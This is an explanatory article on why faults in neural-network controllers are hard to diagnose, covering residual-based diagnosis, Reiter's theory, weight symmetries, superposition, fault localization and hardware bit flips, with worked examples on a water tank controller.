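# Diagnosing neural networks in safety-critical control: why normal and faulty are hard to tell apart

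## Fault diagnosis and learned controllers: the basic ideas

Fault diagnosis is the branch of engineering that uses measurements from a running machine to determine whether it is behaving normally and, if not, what is wrong with it. Its methods were developed for equipment whose correct behaviour engineers could write down: valves, motors, pumps and sensors. Engineers now also use neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following written rules, to control some of that equipment. A neural network whose output commands a physical system, or directly shapes those commands, is a *learned controller*. The physical system, such as an aircraft, robot arm or reactor, is the *plant*. Where a wrong command could kill someone, a person or a device must continually judge whether the learned controller can still be trusted, and the established methods of fault diagnosis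 are the natural place to start.

### The feedback loop

Almost every automatic control system runs in a loop. A sensor measures the plant, which is the system being controlled. The controller compares the measurement with the value its operators want and computes a command, which an actuator (a motor, a valve, a brake) carries out. The plant responds, the sensor measures the result, and the loop repeats, often many times a second. Because the loop is closed, a wrong measurement misinforms anyone watching and also leads the controller to move the plant.

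A network can sit at several points in this loop. At one extreme, it handles only perception. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues, 2020) considers a network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing and passes the runway's position to conventional navigation systems. This network doesn't move the control surfaces itself, but if it mistakes a motorway for the runway, the aircraft may head for the motorway. At the other extreme, a single network does everything. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) describes "end-to-end" driving, where the network turns raw camera or sensor data into driving actions. Other networks fall between these extremes. They receive ordinary measurements, such as temperatures or pressures, and compute the command that a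 hand-written formula would otherwise supply. Engineers can train these by reinforcement learning, in which the controller improves by trial and error on the process or on a simulation of it.

### Diagnosis by residuals

The oldest form of supervision is the limit check: sound an alarm if the pressure goes above a set value. Isermann (2004), in *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, grants that limit checks are simple and reliable, but they respond only once something has changed a good deal, and they usually cannot identify the cause. The remedy is to run a mathematical model of the plant alongside the plant itself. The model predicts what the sensor ought to read, ŷ(t), and the diagnostic system subtracts this from what the sensor does read, y(t):

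r(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t)

The difference r(t) is the *residual*. It stays close to zero in a healthy system. When it crosses a threshold, the system raises an alarm and carries out a response chosen in advance.

For example, a pump might draw 0.50 cubic metres of water a minute from a tank with a floor area of 2 square metres, while a controller adjusts the inflow to hold the level at 3.00 metres. Suppose the level sensor then starts to read too high, by an extra 1 centimetre each minute. The controller responds by cutting the inflow to 0.48 cubic metres a minute. The true level then falls by 1 centimetre a minute while the reading stays at 3.00 metres, so a low-level alarm on that sensor would never sound.

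The model calculates the level from the two flows instead. Water leaves the tank 0.02 cubic metres a minute faster than it enters, so with a floor area of 2 square metres, the level falls 1 centimetre a minute. After t minutes the model predicts ŷ(t) = 3.00 − 0.01t metres, the sensor still reads 3.00, and the residual is 0.01t. With a threshold of 5 centimetres, the alarm goes off after about five minutes, when the true level is 2.95 metres. The operator switches to a spare sensor and the tank refills.

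The threshold is 5 centimetres rather than 1 because real readings jitter. Linköping University's *Diagnosis of nonlinear systems* (2019), a laboratory exercise with a more elaborate version of this tank, requires students to set each threshold so that a healthy system crosses it with a probability of about 0.1%. If the jitter follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 centimetres, that threshold is about 4.9 centimetres. At one reading a minute, it still produces one or two false alarms a day. A threshold of 10 centimetres would eliminate nearly all of them but delay detection of the drift by five minutes.

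Detecting a fault is easier than identifying it. The Linköping exercise has two tanks, one draining into the other, and ten possible faults: one in the pump, four in the sensors, three leaks and two partial blockages. The residual for the upper tank's level responds to a pump fault, a fault in that tank's level sensor and a blockage in the pipe below it, so it cannot distinguish between them. But the upper tank drains by gravity, so its outflow can be calculated from its level. Comparing the calculated outflow with the flow meter reading gives a second residual, which stays near zero when only the pump is at fault. An engineer adds residuals until each fault produces a different pattern, or until it is clear that some faults cannot be told apart with the available sensors.

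The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery shows the danger of not making such a calculation. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that during the start-up of a distillation tower, the level reading fell from 97 to 78 percent of the instrument's range in about three hours, while the liquid rose to 158 feet in the 170-foot tower. The operator thought the falling reading was normal. For much of that time, the instruments showed some 20,000 barrels a day flowing in and about 4,100 flowing out. The outflow figure was false, but even these readings implied that the tower was gaining more than 600 barrels an hour. The control system displayed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the balance between them.

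Isermann illustrates the method with a motor-driven flap that regulates the cabin pressure of a passenger aircraft and has a second motor on standby. The model of the motor's electrical side is a single equation, in which the applied voltage equals the resistance times the current, plus a constant times the speed. The difference between the two sides, calculated from measurements, is a residual. From this residual, three others, and running estimates of quantities such as resistance and friction, the diagnostic system obtains eight symptoms, which a set of rules maps to ten different faults. Some faults are hard to distinguish. For example, a rise in the motor's resistance and an offset in the voltage measurement differ in only one symptom. The system can still tell which part has gone wrong, and if it is the motor, the standby motor can take over.

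All of this rests on three things that the engineer must have before the machine starts:

1. a reference for normal behaviour, such as the motor equation or the conservation of water;
2. a list of the faults that might occur;
3. a link from each symptom, or pattern of symptoms, to a fault on the list.

A learned controller puts all three in doubt. The first is the reference, because no document states what the values inside a trained network should be. In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) trace this difficulty to how the system is described. In their account, control theory analyses systems given as explicit equations, but a network's behaviour is implicit in its data and training, so the analysis does not apply directly.

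Residuals on the plant remain useful whatever computes the commands, but they can't reveal a bad command if the plant responds to it as the model predicts. Suppose the tank's sensors all work correctly and its controller is a network that shuts off the inflow for some unusual combination of readings. The level falls by 25 centimetres a minute. The model, given the same flows, predicts the same fall, so the residual stays at zero even as the tank runs dry.

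### Faults, errors and failures

In computing, "fault", "error" and "failure" name successive links in a chain, though people often use them interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definitions. A *fault* is a defect, an *error* is the wrong internal value it causes, and a *failure* is wrong behaviour visible from outside. Suppose a bit in one of a network's stored numbers flips from 0 to 1. This fault stays dormant until the computation uses the number. The wrong intermediate result is an error, and a wrong command to the rudder is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure, because a later step overwrites the bad value or does not need it.

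Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system meets its written specification but the specification is inadequate. Sometimes people recognise such a failure only by its consequences.

Control engineers define these terms differently. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), in its *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, reserves "failure" for a permanent loss of function and calls an intermittent lapse a "malfunction". The computing usage suits learned controllers better, because a network can give one disastrous command and work correctly afterwards.

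Faults also differ in origin. A *random hardware fault* is a physical defect or disturbance that occurs at an unpredictable time, such as a worn contact or a memory bit flipped by radiation. Forsberg and colleagues note that deep networks (networks with many layers) are often exposed to bit flips because the chips that run them can contain a great deal of buffer memory. A *systematic fault* comes from design or training and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software bugs are the usual example. IADC's *Random Failure*, a drilling-industry lexicon entry that quotes an international reliability standard, explains that bugs are present from the start and cause failures when the input data activate them. A fault's origin determines which defences work. Having three copies of a computer vote on the answer protects against a flipped bit in one of them, but not against bad training, because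 three copies of the same network will all give the same wrong answer.

The usual defence against random hardware faults is the *self-test*, a check that a device runs on its own parts. Texas Instruments' safety documentation for one of its control chips lists a built-in test of the processor and a checksum of memory that should not change. A checksum is a short number computed from all the stored bits; if it no longer matches the recorded value, some bit has changed. Engineers rate such tests by their *diagnostic coverage*, the share of a part's failure rate that they detect or control. If a memory chip has an expected 100 failures per billion hours and its tests detect 90 of them, the coverage is 90%. Engineers can calculate coverage for hardware because hardware has a failure rate, but a gap in a network's training has none. A chip can therefore have excellent coverage while the network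 running on it has a serious defect.

Once a test has found a fault, the system should move to a *safe state*, a condition in which it endangers nobody. For a factory press or a conveyor belt, that usually means stopping. Avižienis and colleagues call a system "fail-halt" if, to an acceptable extent, it fails only by halting. Some systems have no safe state to move to. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and switching off its controller may be worse than leaving a doubtful one in charge, so another controller must take over.

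### What a network computes, and what a monitor can read

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It consists of units in layers, and each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the unit's *activation*, and it becomes an input to the next layer. A common choice for f leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

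Suppose a tiny network controls the tank. Its inputs are the shortfall in level, 0.2 metres, and the rate of fall, 0.1 metres a minute. One unit has weights 1.5 and 2.0 and constant −0.1, so its sum is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.40, and its activation is also 0.40. Another has weights −1.0 and 1.0 and no constant, so its sum is −0.10 and its activation is zero. The output unit weights the first activation by 0.5 and the second by 0.8. The total is 0.20, a command to raise the inflow by 0.20 cubic metres a minute. An engineer can check the inputs and the command because they are physical quantities, but the activation of 0.40 does not correspond to any physical quantity. A network that processes camera images may have millions of such activations.

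A training program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the desired ones, or to improve a score for how well the plant behaved. Most developers then freeze the weights. A frozen network is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Other networks keep adjusting their weights in service, and Zhang and Li point out that these need checking during operation because the network in flight is no longer quite the same as the one engineers verified on the ground.

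A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that watches a controller in operation and can raise an alarm or take control away from it. It can read the network's inputs, activations and outputs, and the state of the plant. An unusual input may warn of a problem before the network has computed anything, though many unusual inputs are harmless. The plant's state is the most direct evidence of whether the system is operating safely, but by the time it looks wrong, a bad command may already have taken effect.

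Designers can combine these methods. For the runway-finding network, Forsberg and colleagues sketch a system with an estimator of the network's uncertainty, a small second network that looks for signs of hardware upsets, a record of past outputs for comparison with new ones, and a geometric check for the runway's outline that uses no neural network. They had built only a small part of it and expected a real safety-critical version to be "extremely difficult".

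### Measuring a detector

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. A *false alarm* is an alarm when the controller is sound, and a *miss* is a failure without an alarm. False alarms can be dangerous if the monitor can take control away, because the monitor is then itself a safety device. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, a guide to the main international standard on functional safety, explains that a safety function that does not operate when needed leaves an existing risk in place, while one that operates at the wrong time adds a new risk. For example, an unnecessary handover close to the ground is a hazard that would not exist without the monitor.

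Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Suppose a monitor gives three failing runs the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four sound runs 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 misses one failure and raises one false alarm. A threshold of 0.8 raises no false alarms but misses two failures.

To compare monitors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of failures caught against the share of sound cases that raise an alarm. The AUROC equals the chance that the monitor scores a random failing case above a random sound one. In the example, the failing run has the higher score in ten of the twelve such pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

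The AUROC is convenient but easy to over-interpret. It does not depend on how rare failures are in service, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms if almost every run is sound. It also does not, by itself, show how early an alarm came. That is measured by the *lead time*, the interval between an alarm and the failure it warns of. If the tank's outflow pump starts to suck air at a level of 2.50 metres, the drifting sensor causes a failure after 50 minutes. An alarm at 5 minutes then gives a lead time of 45 minutes, which is ample for a person to walk over and look. If the inflow is shut off completely, the level drops the same half metre in two minutes, so an alarm raised after the shutoff gives a lead time of at most two minutes.

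## Why a trained network has no specified normal state

Nobody can list in advance every way training might go wrong, so the best diagnostic method for a learned controller would be one that needs no list of faults. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) describes such a method. It finds the faulty parts of a system using only a description of how the system works when healthy and an observation that conflicts with that description. The method finds no fault in a network running on sound hardware, even when the network issues dangerous commands.

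### Reiter's theory of diagnosis

The theory has three ingredients. The *system description* is a set of logical sentences about how each part behaves when it is normal and how the parts connect. The *components* are the parts that might be faulty. The *observations* are whatever someone has measured.

Each sentence about a part's behaviour has a condition attached, for example "if this multiplier is not abnormal, its output is the product of its inputs". An engineer starts by assuming that no component is abnormal. If that assumption, the description and the observations contradict one another, something is wrong. A *diagnosis* is then a smallest set of components whose abnormality would remove the contradiction. In symbols, it is a minimal set Δ for which

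SD ∪ OBS ∪ {AB(c) : c in Δ} ∪ {not AB(c) : c not in Δ}

is consistent. SD is the system description, OBS is the observations, and AB(c) means that component c is abnormal. The set has to be minimal because an engineer could remove any contradiction by assuming that everything is broken, which would explain nothing.

One of Reiter's examples is a device with three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier receives 3 and 2, so it should output 6. The first adder sums the outputs of multipliers 1 and 2, and the second sums those of multipliers 2 and 3, so both should show 12. In fact the first shows 10 and the second shows 12. There are four diagnoses:

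- multiplier 1 is faulty (it may be giving 4);
- adder 1 is faulty;
- multipliers 2 and 3 are both faulty (they may be giving 4 and 8);
- multiplier 2 and adder 2 are both faulty.

Multiplier 2 cannot be the only faulty part, because if it gave 4, the second adder would also show 10. To choose among the four, the engineer measures the output of multiplier 1. If it is 4, that multiplier is faulty, and its fault explains all the readings. If it is 6, the engineer considers the other three.

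This requires no knowledge of how multipliers fail. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which applies the theory to sensor networks and computer vision, contrasts it on this point with diagnosis from experience. The engineer still has to decide what counts as a component. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) gives a circuit example in which gates can fail but wires cannot, and calls this "a modeling choice".

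### What the theory finds in a network

A neural network is also an arrangement of multiplications and additions, so the theory seems to fit. Reiter wrote about circuits and medicine, not neural networks, so the theory's implications for a network have to be inferred from its definitions. The natural choice is to treat the units as the components, their equations as the system description, and the inputs and the command as the observations.

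The tiny tank controller has the same weights as before, but the tank is now half a metre too full and its level is steady. The inputs are therefore −0.5 for the shortfall in level and 0 for the rate of fall. The first unit's sum is 1.5 × (−0.5) − 0.1 = −0.85, so its activation is zero. The second unit's sum is −1.0 × (−0.5) = 0.5, which is also its activation. The command is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, which raises the inflow by 0.40 cubic metres a minute. This makes the level rise by 20 centimetres a minute when the tank is already too full.

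Every unit's output matches its equation exactly, so the observations do not conflict with the description. By one of Reiter's propositions, the only diagnosis is then the empty set, meaning that no component is faulty. For a circuit this is the right answer, because an engineer who observes nothing wrong has no reason to suspect a part. Here the tank is about to overflow, but nothing in the description rules this out.

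The theory still works for damaged hardware. If a flipped bit changes the stored 0.8 to another number, the command no longer matches the equations, and the engineer has a conflict to explain.

The engineer could add the missing requirement that the command must not raise the inflow when the tank is too full. The observed command of 0.40 contradicts this requirement whatever the units do, so Reiter's definition yields no diagnosis while that command stays among the observations. The engineer has to remove it and ask which units, if abnormal, would have allowed a safe command. Each of the three units is a diagnosis on its own, because an abnormal output unit may output anything, an activation of 0 instead of 0.5 in the second unit gives a command of 0, and an activation of −0.8 in the first unit cancels the second. In a larger network, almost any unit with enough influence on the command could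 be a diagnosis.

Another measurement does not narrow this down. A probe on the second unit reads 0.5, which matches its equation, and no document specifies that it should have been 0. The multiplier's designer wanted a product, so its value should have been 6, not 4, whereas a unit's equation only contains the weights that training happened to produce. The engineer could choose other components, such as the training data or the training program, but would then have to specify which weights healthy training data produce, and nobody can do that.

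The same gap appears in aviation's development process. Forsberg and colleagues explain that developers normally write black-box requirements, which ignore a system's internal structure, and white-box requirements, which they derive from it. For neural networks, they write, the white-box requirements "obviously need another approach". Engineers cannot fill the gap by testing every input, because there are too many. In the paper's example, colour images of 512 by 512 pixels have 2²⁴ possible colours per pixel, and the number of possible images has about 1.9 million digits. Forsberg and colleagues conclude that engineers can obtain only a statistical description of what the network does.

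### One function, many sets of internal values

Two networks can give the same command for every possible input and have quite different internal values. If an engineer recorded the internal values of a network that works well and made them the standard, another network that works equally well could fail to meet it.

The simplest case is a single unit like those in the tank controller, whose function f, which replaces negative sums with zero, is called ReLU. Its contribution to the output is

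y = v · ReLU(w · x)

where w is the incoming weight and v the outgoing one. Multiply w by any positive number c and divide v by c. Because ReLU(c·w·x) = c · ReLU(w·x), the activation becomes c times as large and y stays the same. In the tank network, the first unit's weights of 1.5 and 2.0 could become 15 and 20, its constant −1, and its outgoing weight 0.05. With a shortfall of 0.2 and a rate of fall of 0.1, its activation is now 4.0 instead of 0.40, but the command is still 0.20. An alarm set to go off at an activation of 1 would sound for one of these networks and stay silent for the other, although the tank could never tell them apart.

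Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey many such changes in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. The available changes depend on the function f. Rescaling works for ReLU and similar functions but, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out, fails for the S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh. With tanh, an engineer can instead reverse the sign of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. With any of these functions, the engineer can also reorder the units in a layer as long as each keeps its own connections. A layer of d units has d! possible orders, about 1.3 trillion for 15 units, so a unit's number in one network doesn't identify the unit with the same role in another.

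An engineer can partly correct for this by dividing each activation by its typical size and matching up units that respond alike, but other differences between networks remain. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied networks with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). They described each network by how similar its activations are for each pair of inputs, a pattern that doesn't change when the units are reordered. They proved that extra units whose effects on the output cancel out can still reshape this pattern, and that the range of possible patterns grows as the network gets wider, up to a limit. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can have almost uncorrelated patterns, and two that compute different functions can have very similar ones. A monitor that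 compared a new controller's pattern with that of a trusted controller could therefore flag a controller that computes the same function or miss one that computes a different function.

They also found a theoretical solution. Among all versions of a network that compute the same function, those with the smallest sum of squared weights have the same pattern, under certain mathematical conditions. Some training methods penalise large weights, but the theorem applies only to the exact minimum. Even then, the pattern would only identify the function that the network computes, and the tank controller's problem is the function itself.

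Retraining may also put every recorded range for a network's activations out of date, even if the new network controls the plant just as well as the old one. Engineers then have to collect the baseline again, whereas a replacement valve has to meet the same data sheet as the old one. Even with only two hidden units, networks that Theiss and colleagues trained from random starting weights on a textbook task (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1) reached six different solutions. If a network keeps learning in service, as on NASA's experimental F-15, its weights may grow even while the aircraft flies well.

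### One activation, many quantities

For a frozen network, an engineer can at least record how each activation usually behaves. If the engineer also knew that one unit tracked the level and another the flow, they could write a sensible rule for each. Some units in image networks do respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

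A leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network can represent more quantities than it has units by having several quantities share the same units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a very small network trained to compress five input quantities into two numbers and then recover them. When the quantities were usually all present at once, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as directions spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon.

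Sharing makes a single activation ambiguous. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. Suppose the first of the two numbers lies along the direction for quantity A. That number is 0.31 both when A is present at 31% of full strength and when A is absent but its neighbour B is at full strength. The network can usually filter out this interference because the quantities rarely occur together, but a monitor that checks only the first number cannot tell these two cases apart.

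It is less certain how far this applies to large networks. Elhage and colleagues were unsure which results from their toy models would generalise, and a polysemantic unit does not prove superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), such units also appear in networks with spare capacity, and rotating a set of separate directions can produce them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns against inferring the cause of polysemanticity from its presence. The cause makes little difference to a monitor, since the activation is ambiguous in every case.

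The problem arises in learned controllers. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, report that no single activation in the layers they study has a meaning a person could name, such as "the gripper is grasping the bowl". They attribute this to superposition, in which each activation mixes several quantities, and use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

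Sharing can also cause bad control. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes small tasks in which a controller's behaviour determines which quantities occur together, and so which ones interfere. Two groups of controllers had the same number of dimensions and an even starting point, but their internal codes came from different mixes of situations. All 40 runs in one group settled on a worse behaviour than the 40 runs in the other. In a related three-quantity task with 64 dimensions available, every run settled on the better behaviour. In the runs that went wrong, the harm came from the way the quantities shared space, not from a defect in any individual unit.

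### Searching for faulty units anyway

Researchers have nevertheless tried to find the units responsible for a network's mistakes. Most of this work concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and are tested on inputs with known right answers. *NNrepair* (2021) records which units are on and off when the network answers correctly, and treats a unit as potentially faulty if its state differs on a failing input. *Causality-based Neural Network Repair* (2022) estimates how much each unit contributes to a measured defect, such as unfair treatment of one group, and selects the top 10% for repair. *DeepFault* (2019) borrows a technique from software debugging, in which a line of code is suspicious if it runs often in failing tests and seldom in passing ones. Because many units contribute to each answer, it looks for a group of "undertrained" units rather than one broken unit.

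A controller is harder to treat this way. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, point out that there is usually no right answer for a single command, that a failure tends to result from a series of commands, and that nobody can judge the network apart from the plant. Their method, Tactical, therefore judges the whole system:

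1. It runs a set of simulated tests and checks each against a written requirement, such as "the car always keeps a safe distance from the car ahead".
2. If a test fails, it finds the moment at which the violation began and looks only at what happened before.
3. For each unit, it checks whether the unit was "active" in that period. Lyu and colleagues tried eight definitions of "active". Under one, the activation must exceed a threshold at some moment. Under another, it must rise by more than a set amount within a short interval.
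4. It counts how often the unit was active in failing tests and in passing tests, and computes a suspiciousness score.

The scoring formula that worked best, Tarantula, is F / (F + P), where F is the share of failing tests in which the unit was active and P is the share of passing tests in which it was active. Suppose 40 tests fail and 60 pass. A unit active in 36 of the failing tests and 15 of the passing tests has F = 0.90 and P = 0.25, and scores 0.78. A unit active in 36 failing tests and 54 passing tests scores 0.50, because it is active in 90% of tests whether they fail or pass.

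To test whether the method points to the right units, Lyu and colleagues created controllers with known faults. They began with eight small networks, of 15 to 60 hidden units, that controlled four simulated plants: a car's cruise control, an engine's fuel supply, a water tank and a steam condenser. Each network passed all 100 of its tests. They then replaced a weight with a random value from the range of the network's existing weights, and kept the altered network if it still passed between 10% and 90% of the tests. They also combined such changes to produce networks with two or three faults. Of the 3,504 resulting faulty cases, they used 716 to tune the method and 2,788 to test it. A "faulty" unit here is one that the researchers had altered, and the original weight provides a reference that a badly trained network lacks.

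They measured what share of the altered units appeared in Tactical's list of suspects as the list grew from one unit to a fifth of the network. Random choice scores about 0.10. Defining "active" as a rise in activation works best, averaging about 0.21 across the 12 combinations of controller and requirement. This means that a list of a tenth of the units contains roughly a fifth of the altered ones. Scores range from 0.30 for one fuel controller to 0.10, no better than chance, for one steam-condenser controller. These figures average over seven scoring formulas, so the best formula alone may do somewhat better. Still, the result is modest, given that these faults definitely exist and have a specific location.

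The repair results look much stronger. Lyu and colleagues used a search program to look for better weights for the suspicious units in 12 of the altered controllers and in six that had really trained badly and passed between 53% and 89% of their tests. All 18 reached 100%. But the search maximised the number of tests passed, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how the controllers handle other inputs. They also did not try the same repair on randomly chosen units. If a change to almost any influential unit can remove a bad command, as the tank example suggests, a successful repair does not show that the repaired units were the cause. Tactical is useful for improving a controller between versions, but it needs a collection of failures first.

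### Defining normal without a specification

Doctors diagnose hearts without a design document. Reiter's theory includes the rule that an adult's heart rate is normally between 70 and 90 beats a minute. Such a rule can serve as a system description, and a rate of 140 conflicts with it. So perhaps a network does not need a specification either. Engineers could define its normal state by how the plant behaves, or by statistics on the network's usual behavior.

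Checking behaviour is safer than checking activations where engineers can write the rule. "Never raise the inflow when the tank is too full" catches the tank controller's bad command before the pump carries it out. The rule does not depend on activations, so rescaling, superposition and retraining do not affect it. However, the engineer learns only that the command is wrong, not which part of the network or its training to correct. The rule also covers only the dangers that someone thought of, and Avižienis and colleagues include inadequate specification as a source of failures in their taxonomy.

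For many commands there is no such rule. Whether a car should brake slightly harder may become clear only over the next few seconds, and waiting to see how the plant responds uses up lead time. Perception is harder still, because nobody can define in pixels what a runway looks like. The standard of success can also change during a flight. Forsberg and colleagues note that the critical error far from the ground is to take something else for a runway, while close to the ground it is to miss an obstacle on the runway.

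Statistics can supply a reference for any network, even one that no engineer understands. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, raise an alarm when a robot's internal features differ from those in successful runs. But a normal range for an activation applies to only one version of one network, and it describes what was usual in the data, which may not be what is safe. The normal range for a heart, by contrast, applies to most adults, and doctors have learned over a long time which departures from it are dangerous.

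The tank controller shows both kinds of error. When the tank is half a metre too full, the two activations are 0 and 0.5. Each value is ordinary by itself, because the first unit gives 0 whenever the level is steady and on target, and the second gives 0.5 when the level is on target but falling by half a metre a minute. A monitor with a separate range for each unit would therefore miss the dangerous command. A monitor that checked both units together might detect it, because this pair of values occurs only when the tank is too full. If instead a drain valve jams open and the level, still on target, starts to fall by 2 metres a minute, the activations jump to 3.9 and 2.0. These are far outside their usual ranges, so either monitor would raise an alarm, even though the network's command raises the inflow by 3.55 cubic metres a minute, close to the 4 the tank needs.

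## Why failures look random and pass fixed tests

Suppose a learned controller gives three bad commands in a year, on days with nothing obvious in common, and passes its self-test every morning. An engineer would suspect a worn contact if the controller were a relay, but a network's failures could have three quite different explanations. The hardware may have made a brief computing error. The network may have correctly computed what its weights prescribe for a rare input. Or the program may contain randomness, so that the same input does not always give the same command.

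To tell these causes apart, the engineer can record the controller's exact inputs and replay them many times through the same network on another computer. If the bad command recurs every time, the likely cause is the training. If it never recurs, the most likely cause is the hardware, and if it recurs only sometimes, the program probably contains some randomness. The cause matters because a check that works well for one can be useless for another.

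### Bit flips and masking

Computers often store a network's weights as 32-bit numbers. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent and 23 hold a fraction, and the value is

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127)

For 0.5, the fraction is zero and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. The effect of a single flipped bit depends on which bit it is:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
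| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Last fraction bit | 0.5 plus about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Only one of the 32 possible flips makes the number larger than 1.

In the tank controller, 0.5 is the weight that the output unit gives to the first activation. When the tank is 0.2 metres low and falling by 0.1 metres a minute, that activation is 0.40. Flipping the weight's top exponent bit then produces a command of about 7 × 10³⁷ cubic metres a minute, and the inflow valve opens all the way. But when the level is steady and on target, the activation is zero, so the corrupted weight is multiplied by zero and the command is the same as before the flip. Engineers call this *masking*, and it can make a lasting fault look intermittent. Here, the controller gives a wrong command only when the tank is low or draining.

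Rounding can also mask errors. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator* (2024) examines a chip design in which a rounding stage can drop a wrong bit from the end of a number.

Researchers measure masking by *fault injection*, which means deliberately flipping bits and observing the effect. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) lists a 2017 paper by Li and colleagues among the early studies, which flipped random bits in classifiers and measured the loss of accuracy. In 2021 Chen, Li and Pattabiraman proposed a defence called Ranger, which restricts the values inside a network to an expected range so that a number like 10³⁸ cannot spread to later layers.

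Accuracy on separate images is a poor guide to performance in control, where each command affects the next input. In *CREATE*, Xie, Wan and colleagues (2026) injected faults into a complete agent that plays Minecraft. A language model, the planner, splits a task such as making a stone pickaxe into steps, and a smaller network, the controller, chooses each movement. They wanted to save power by running the chip at a lower voltage, which causes occasional arithmetic errors. They flipped random bits in the results of the networks' multiplications and repeated each trial at least 100 times. The agent's success rate collapsed when about 2 in every 100 million of the planner's bits were wrong. The controller tolerated errors until about 1 in 10,000 of its bits were wrong, a rate 5,000 times as high.

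One reason is that the planner runs once for many movements, so a single garbled instruction can mislead the agent for a long time. The controller runs at every step, so its next command can make up for a bad one. The planner is also fragile because a few of its activations are far larger than the rest, and the network rescales each layer using the average and spread of its values. In one example, an error moved that average from 5.36 to 9.93, which distorted the whole layer.

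Timing also mattered. Errors did little harm while the agent wandered looking for trees, and much more while it was chopping one down, which takes a series of well-aimed blows. An agent in Minecraft can often recover from a bad command with later ones, but an aircraft close to the ground may not have time to do so.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a car controlled by OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system whose network estimates the position of the lane and the car ahead. They flipped two bits in the network's weights during drives of up to a minute. When they chose the bits at random, the car left its lane in 1% of drives, the same as with no fault. When they used a search program to choose the most damaging bits and the most dangerous moment, the car left its lane in 76% of drives. However,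 the random trials flipped only sign bits, so they never produced the huge values that flipping an exponent bit can.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar gap for a robot policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In simulation, 300 random bit flips did no harm, but a handful of deliberately chosen ones reduced the policy's success rate to zero.

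Radiation flips bits at random, so results from random flips are the relevant ones for ordinary hardware faults. But these results average over many harmless flips and a few disastrous ones, and a small study will usually miss the disastrous ones. If one flip in 100,000 is disastrous, 400 random trials have only a 0.4% chance of including one.

### Silent data corruption

A bit flip from radiation happens once, and reloading the weights removes it. A manufacturing defect in a chip can produce wrong results repeatedly, but only under certain conditions. When a program finishes normally with a wrong answer and no error message, engineers call this *silent data corruption*.

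Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about one in every 1,000 chips in Google's data centres has defects that cause silent data corruption. When they tested processors with known defects, the median rate was 820 wrong outputs per million hours, or about one every seven weeks.

Fixed tests miss most defective machines. On one widely used type of server, tests before and after the machines went into service caught 41% of the defective ones. Engineers found another 49% from suspicious events in the machines' records, and checks inside users' software found the remaining 10%. Google returned some chips it considered defective to the manufacturers, who could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them. Some of those chips may have been sound, because engineers cannot always tell which chip in a machine is faulty.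 But a chip's voltage, temperature and internal state also vary, so a defective chip can pass a test it failed the day before.

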